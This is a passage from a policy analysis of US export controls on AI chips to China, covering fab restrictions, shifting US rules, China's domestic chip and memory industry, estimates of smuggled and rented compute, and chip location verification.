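The rule took effect on 19 November, and a day later The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtained US licences. Chinese designers would mostly be limited to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. This is a clear example of a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. US officials changed what a Taiwanese company would make for Chinese customers without having to inspect any factories.

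The rule also affected companies that have nothing to do with AI. Processes of 16 and 14 nm are about ten years old, and manufacturers use them to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back shipments for non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says TSMC had not confirmed this, and nobody has published how many shipments were held or for how long. The harm to designers in some friendly countries is clearer. Israeli companies cannot become authorised, so Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

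The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2024 that it designed its controls to avoid significant effects on global commercial supply chains. That goal is hard to combine with a rule that fabs can apply reliably. Total processing performance (TPP) identifies AI chips fairly well, but a fab can't measure it from a design. A fab does know which manufacturing process it uses for a chip, but a rule based on the process also covers many phone chips.

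### Changes of direction since 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious of the controls. It sorted countries into tiers and required a licence to export AI chips to any of them, with exceptions for trade that BIS considered low-risk. It also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This control is much harder to enforce than one on chips, because an employee or a thief can copy a file of weights.

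Companies and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, so nobody found out whether the rule would have worked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts of the rule were still valid. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

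In the meantime the administration had made it easier to sell chips to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. On 13 January 2026 BIS changed its policy for chips up to about that level from a presumption that it would refuse a licence to a decision case by case. The threshold of 4,800 still determined which chips needed a licence, but a chip with more than three times that score could now get one. Mondaq (2026) lists the main conditions:

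- The total TPP of the product sold to China and Macau must stay below 50% of the total sold to customers in the United States for use there.
- The sales must not delay any American customer or take up fab capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.
- The seller must show that the buyer will keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.

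A day later Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for American data centres and most other American uses. The tariff in effect gave the US government a quarter of the value of H200 sales to China. Governments do not usually earn money from exports they restrict for national security reasons, and the revenue gives the US government a reason to approve more of them.

Few sales followed. In August 2026, Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*, and in November it said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The November 2026 rule then tightened the controls again by restricting fabs and limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National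 Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Members of Congress from both parties now want to make such reversals harder. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, would have US officials negotiate with allies for a set period and then apply American controls to the allies' companies anyway. An earlier version would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would only require them to get US permission.

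Neither act is law yet. Their supporters want to pass them, together with a bill on tracking chips, as part of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but both chambers still have to approve a common text and the president has to sign it. The journalist Eastland reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the three measures. The negotiators had not released the final text at that point. Congress will probably pass the bill, since it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

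These reversals had little to do with the controls' technical feasibility. TSMC could check its customers just as well in 2025, when BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule, as in 2026. The narrow supply chain makes chips controllable, but it also makes the controls depend on a handful of companies and the few governments that can command them, any of which can weaken the controls. In 2025 Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers in buying AI chips. Support for new controls grew a year later, partly because of allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry calls unfounded. A rule meant to last for decades would have to survive many such changes in political support.

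### Nvidia's and ASML's objections

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The worry is that Chinese customers will otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers, which will spend the money on better chips and may eventually compete with Nvidia elsewhere. Nvidia has already lost most of its business in China. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

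Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers can use the extra customers only if they can make enough good chips, and that restrictions on tools and memory prevent this. They present the MATCH Act partly as a way to keep China from developing chips that could compete with Nvidia's. This reply is reasonable if the controls on tools hold, but it means that the success of controls on chip sales depends on controls further up the supply chain. The lost sales also hurt Nvidia less while AI chips are scarce, because it can sell most of those chips to other customers. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks answered that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which he had proposed for that purpose.

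ASML has more to lose, as it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, warned in January 2023 that if China could not buy the machines, it would develop them itself, even if that took a long time. The usual answer is that a long delay is worthwhile. ASML needed decades to develop EUV, with the help of specialised suppliers in several countries, and China would have to replace many of those suppliers as well as ASML. The value of a delay depends on its purpose. Ten years would be very valuable to a government that expects the decisive advances in AI to come within five, but much less valuable to one that wants China to stay behind permanently.

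### Advantage over China and slower AI everywhere

The official purpose of the controls has been the same throughout. BIS described the rules of 2022 and 2023 as restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". None of the rules limits how many chips American companies may own, and some of the conditions for exporting H200s exist to protect American supply. The 50% cap makes sense only as a way to keep the US ahead of China, because if American customers bought twice as many H200s, Chinese customers could buy twice as many too, and AI development would speed up in both countries.

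By one measure, the United States is far ahead of China. Epoch AI could attribute only about 5% of the world's AI compute to Chinese companies. Nobody knows what that share would have been without the controls, but Chinese technology companies could have afforded many more chips. BIS judged in January 2025 that its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" chips from reaching China. It has few resources to improve on this, as the US budget for 2026 set aside at least $10 million to enforce the rules on AI chips, about the launch price of 300 H100s.

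The same controls have probably done little to slow AI worldwide. When demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in Shanghai goes to a data centre in Texas or Norway. To slow AI everywhere, a government would have to limit what TSMC makes for Nvidia, Google and the other approved designers. Some of the legal tools exist, since BIS already decides which designers may order advanced chips without a licence and can remove a company from the list. But such a limit would hurt the largest American companies instead of their Chinese competitors, and covering chips that never leave the United States would require a new law.

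The two aims can conflict. A government that wants to stay ahead of China may accept that the controls push China to build its own fabs and machines, as long as these remain inferior. For anyone who hopes that governments will one day limit AI chips everywhere, a separate Chinese supply chain is a serious problem even if its chips are worse. Neither ASML nor TSMC could then restrict the world's supply, and no worldwide limit would work without China's consent.

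## China's effort to make its own AI chips

The Chinese government was working towards its own chip supply chain long before the 2022 US controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund, which at first paid for basic factories. According to Tom's Hardware, the goal of the fund's third phase, from 2025 to 2040, is a fully independent supply chain in which Chinese companies make every tool in the fab.

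To make its own AI chips, China needs lithography machines, fabs that can print advanced chips with them, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and chip designs that AI developers are willing to use. It is furthest behind in lithography, but in 2026 a shortage of memory limited its output more.

### Lithography machines

Lithography machines can print finer patterns when they use light of a shorter wavelength. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines add a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the focus. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV machines print difficult patterns in fewer steps, with less risk of error.

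Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so its leading fabs rely on immersion machines, nearly all of them from ASML. An immersion machine prints features of the 28 nm generation in one exposure. To reach 7 nm, a fab has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns. This technique, called multipatterning, is slower and more expensive.

In July 2026, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion machines, with the first due that year at SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale production for around the mid-2030s. "Mass production" is a generous description, since James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. In September,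 Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* said that no Chinese company was yet mass-producing immersion machines, but that this might change in two to five years. The mid-2030s forecast now looks too pessimistic, though a handful of machines does not refute it.

A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. According to Reuters reporting cited by TrendForce (2026), the prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but TrendForce describes 2030 as the more widely accepted date.

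In autumn 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source with an output of about 15 watts. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the light where it is generated, while ASML measures what remains after the collecting mirror. ASML and its supplier Cymer needed about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, which was still too little for mass production. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

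South Korean experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. China does much better with other chipmaking tools, and its companies already mass-produce world-class machines for etching, cleaning and coating wafers.

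### Making processors without EUV

SMIC makes most of the processors for Huawei, the phone and telecoms company that is also China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

SMIC also has a lower yield (the share of chips that work) than TSMC. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's yield below 50% for the 7 nm generation, compared with 90% at TSMC. Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips because these use large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would. The same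 calculation gives 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in its best chip of 2025, and 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, the size it chose for 2026.

Huawei could use the larger dies in 2025 because many of them came from TSMC. Despite the controls, it had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary in 2024. It now depends much more on SMIC, although other Chinese fabs may help. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026) reports that Hua Hong is moving to 7 nm, and Huawei is building three fabs of its own, according to a Financial Times report cited by Geopolitechs.

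### Why memory limits output

When an AI model generates text, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the processor spends much of its time waiting for that data.

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but it cannot yet make HBM in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, only 20% to 30% of its most advanced HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT has sent samples to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Huawei also designs HBM but has not said who makes it.

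Chinese companies prepared for the American ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China by buying about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and it estimates that Huawei's production that year will still depend heavily on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM |
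| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half have slower memory, which restricts them mainly to the first stage of inference, when the model reads a prompt. The figure for smuggled memory is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors.

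Memory may soon stop being the main limit. The consultancy SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from within China, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from almost 3 times to 9 times, largely because of better processors.

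AI chips are scarce and expensive in China. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, puts the new price above $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 outside China and performs almost seven times as many operations per second as the 950DT. A rack of B300s that sells for $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The same article estimates that Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 is far above 5 million, while Chinese designers can supply at most 3.5 million, about a million of them made abroad.

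### Huawei's designs and their software

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei has brought the next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months to early 2027, and plans to roughly double performance with each generation. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Huawei's approach suits some tasks well, but data often has to cross several shared links to reach a distant chip, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system. It also plans to stack processor dies from 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. Most of the machines needed to bond the dies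 are not subject to export controls.

China could make up for weak chips by using more of them if it could make enough, but at present it has neither the memory nor enough working processors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that weak chips need not hold China back. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he pointed out that AI calculations can run in parallel and asked why China couldn't just use four or ten times as many chips.

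Software is another obstacle. Developers have spent almost two decades improving programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and has more bugs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for inference. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the number Epoch AI estimates will be made in 2026. Training on Chinese chips may be catching up. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them,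 a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

### China's output and total compute

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It calculated how many chips Huawei's memory supply allows and multiplied each type by its theoretical speed. The estimate doesn't account for software or memory speed, so Huawei's real position is probably worse. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, estimated 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even with very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make.

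Other Chinese designers add little computing power relative to the number of chips they make. Cambricon should make about 300,000 chips in 2026, and Alibaba and Baidu together about a million. At the speeds that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives for their earlier chips, these would equal roughly 200,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

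China's total compute is harder to estimate than its chip production, because many of the chips it uses are smuggled or rented abroad. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk counted chips by origin and found 460,000 H100-equivalents imported legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and about 1,026,000 rented. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the chips needed for the AI services and training that Chinese companies run, then assumed that 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment. Both methods gave 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is weak evidence for that total, because assuming 10% or 30% in the second method would have been just as defensible and would have given 5.6 or 1.9 million.

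A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is higher. It puts China's AI computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips providing about 65% of the 2027 figure, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 1 million | Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented ones |
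| ChinaTalk, by supply, spring 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, by demand, spring 2026 | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | Chips needed for estimated training and inference |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese and rented chips |

For comparison, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the US share was close to the 72% that customs records suggest, the country had about 14 million, five times ChinaTalk's figure for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of individual AI supercomputers, also found a five-to-one ratio, with 75% of that performance in the United States and 15% in China.

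China is less short of data centres than of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States.

### Did the controls buy time or create a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Huawei used foreign parts when it could get them. Its best chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Without the controls, Huawei could have kept ordering as much of both as it could afford, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines. On this view, the controls have gained the United States several years, and its lead in computing power will last until at least 2030.

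Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on merit. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls and now sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. After the new US rule of November 2026, Tencent considered moving up to half its planned 2027 Nvidia spending, at least $4.2 billion, to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar plans, according to a Reuters report described in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026).

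Because of the controls, many Chinese chip designers can no longer use foreign fabs. American Affairs argues that their access to advanced chips now depends on how fast China's own toolmakers and fabs improve. As more developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find bugs that the company can fix. Geopolitechs argues that customers who have switched to Ascend may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifts the controls.

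China's effort began before the export controls, so they cannot have caused all of it. But subsidies alone had not persuaded Chinese AI companies to give up better foreign chips, and the events of 2025 are the best evidence that restrictions helped persuade them. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Chinese officials began urging companies to switch to domestic chips after the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. When the United States later allowed sales of the faster H200, few followed.

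Extra customers do little to help Huawei while it cannot fill its existing orders. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, admits that it lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China. The orders bring in money for new factories, but those take years to build. In the meantime, Chinese companies get less compute. Tencent's total spending will probably be lower in 2027 than in 2026, and its president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". The evidence therefore favours the supporters for the rest of this decade, though the critics may well be right about the 2030s.

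If Chinese fabs bought domestic chipmaking tools even where the United States allows foreign ones, the government's own plans would explain the shift to domestic tools better than US export controls do. So far, Chinese companies still seem to buy foreign machines when they can, which suggests that bans push them towards domestic ones. Machines for bonding stacked dies, for example, are mostly uncontrolled, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27% to 45% during 2025.

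It will also become clearer how long the controls stay effective. The ban on HBM began in December 2024, so if CXMT reaches SK Hynix's present yield by 2028, that control will have worked for about four years. The lithography controls are best judged by how many Chinese immersion machines are making chips for sale, since prototypes and trade-fair models are weak evidence.

### What a second supply chain means for a worldwide limit

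Even China's small output would undermine a worldwide limit that left it out. Huawei's 2026 production would be enough, on paper, for about 30 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is most of what the world had at the end of 2025.

Inspectors would have more fabs to watch, but still not many. Tom's Hardware lists eight fabs that Chinese memory companies operate and seven they are building or planning, with the city for all but two of the planned ones. The data centres are visible as well. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. That gives it about 7%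 of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States.

What happens inside these buildings is much harder to find out from outside. Journalists can name China's memory fabs but not the company that makes Huawei's HBM. Once Chinese fabs use Chinese lithography machines, a regulator can no longer find new fabs by following ASML's deliveries. Inspectors would need access to Chinese toolmakers, fabs and packaging plants, which only the Chinese government can grant. The government would have little reason to grant it to enforce a limit that froze each country's compute at its present level, because the United States would keep its lead of about five to one.

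## Smuggled chips, rented chips and plans to track location

A large fab is hard to hide, but the chips it makes are small, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and leave the factory in large numbers. To control them after they leave, a government has to know where they are and who is using them. China is the best test of whether this is possible, because the United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips from Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's count from spring 2026, smuggled and rented chips still made up just over half of China's AI computing power.

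### How many chips smugglers have brought to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. In theory, 660,000 H100s could carry out more than 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, but many different buyers own them.

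Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. These covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine-tenths of them from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. (Megaspeed says it complies with export law.) Epoch AI lowered the total because courts have not yet confirmed most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly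 traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Epoch AI then raised the total to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all diverted chips, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It added roughly a fifth for chips that users import without a dealer. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

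The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. If investigators have found 80% of it, the true total is a quarter larger than what they found, but if they have found 10%, it is ten times as large. Epoch AI took its central figure partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. The combined range is narrower than either of the two separate ranges, partly because Epoch AI averaged them, so the real uncertainty may be greater than the combined range suggests.

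An earlier estimate by CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI modelled the dealers in much the same way as CNAS. Both sources suggest that the trade grew quickly. In late 2023 CNAS thought that smuggling was still fairly small, and Epoch AI puts the 2025 total at 480,000 H100-equivalents, about three times its 2024 figure.

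Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia, in an October 2026 statement, called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. Even the alleged diversion alone amounts to about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

### What trade records and inspections reveal

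As the United States tightened its controls, trade figures showed Southeast Asian countries importing far more AI chips than their economies seemed to need, an early sign that chips were taking a new route. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, ranks Singapore third, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth among the world's importers of these chips.

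But an import record shows only that a chip arrived. A chip that entered Malaysia may be serving a local customer or a Chinese company that rents it over the internet, or it may have left the country. Malaysia's import figures therefore cannot show how many chips smugglers took to China.

Electricity use could help inspectors detect missing chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre missing 50,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts less than expected from its imports. An inspector would then have to find out whether the chips had gone or were just switched off.

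Large machines can leave records even inside China. The United States has never allowed exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested in 2025 that racks of them were too heavy to smuggle, at nearly two tons each. Thomas recounts in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* that Bloomberg traced one to a data centre in Shanghai in November 2026. A company at the site had used the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Reporters took a serial number from the loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. They could not find out how the rack had reached China.

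Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments. By then the chips are usually in use. Buyers can also sometimes keep getting chips after a supplier refuses to sell to them. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest processors that November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

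Inspectors could look for missing chips in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls such visits effective but labour-intensive. BIS has limited resources for the number of chips it controls, and there is no system for accrediting outside auditors to help. IAPS adds that a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can sometimes evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive.

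### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use chips it does not possess by renting time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. It can send its data and programs there over the internet and download the results, including any model it trains. The chips never enter China, so customs inspections there cannot detect this use.

Renting chips was apparently legal for years. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Its October 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then moved to neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

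The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 restricts this business. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

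Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that pool their computing over a network count as one.
- The limit includes chips that a company from another country rents in order to train a model for a Chinese company.
- It can apply to chips that are already in place. If a foreign data centre later starts to provide this much computing to Chinese companies, it needs permission, as The National Law Review explains. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.
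- A supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to explain, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers, according to Holland & Knight.

The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the customer is. McGuire expects smugglers to move to other countries in response, and wants the US government to be told about every very large chip purchase worldwide.

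The rule does not apply inside the United States. McGuire calls this a huge loophole and expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless BIS closes it. American chips would still be training Chinese models, but the US government could inspect those data centres or order them to stop much more easily than ones in Malaysia.

An argument for leaving rentals legal, raised in ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, also rests on that possibility. Rentals earn money for American companies, and the owner of the chips can cut the customer off at any time. A government that mainly wants to know what Chinese companies are doing may therefore prefer rented chips to smuggled ones. But cutting off a customer does not take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

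The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS now says that the 2023 rule always covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies, and it advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but as of mid-November the Senate had not scheduled a vote. Nvidia, which warned in July that the proposal could hurt its business, said in November that it supported giving the new rule a clear basis in law.

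A regulator cannot see from outside who is renting a chip, so the rule depends on the honesty and care of data centre owners and their customers. The owners have good records, but those who earn most of their income from Chinese customers also have a strong reason to misreport what those records show.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Several American lawmakers want chips to help verify their own location. The most popular alternative to satellite navigation measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Satellite navigation would not work well because its signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake.

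1. A landmark server, which stands at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip uses a secret key, which its manufacturer stored inside it, to sign the number, and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from that particular chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

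If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,800 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is not in China. Indirect cables, slow equipment and forwarding the signal to a chip in another country can only add to the delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. Officials can narrow the area further by combining replies from several servers.

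The method works best far from a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule China out only if it received a reply within little more than a millisecond. Officials would have to place landmark servers close to the data centres in countries like Vietnam.

Location verification would cost little by the standards of the chip industry. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than the launch price of 400 H100s. A demonstration with H100s used servers from Google's cloud service, so new ones may not be necessary.

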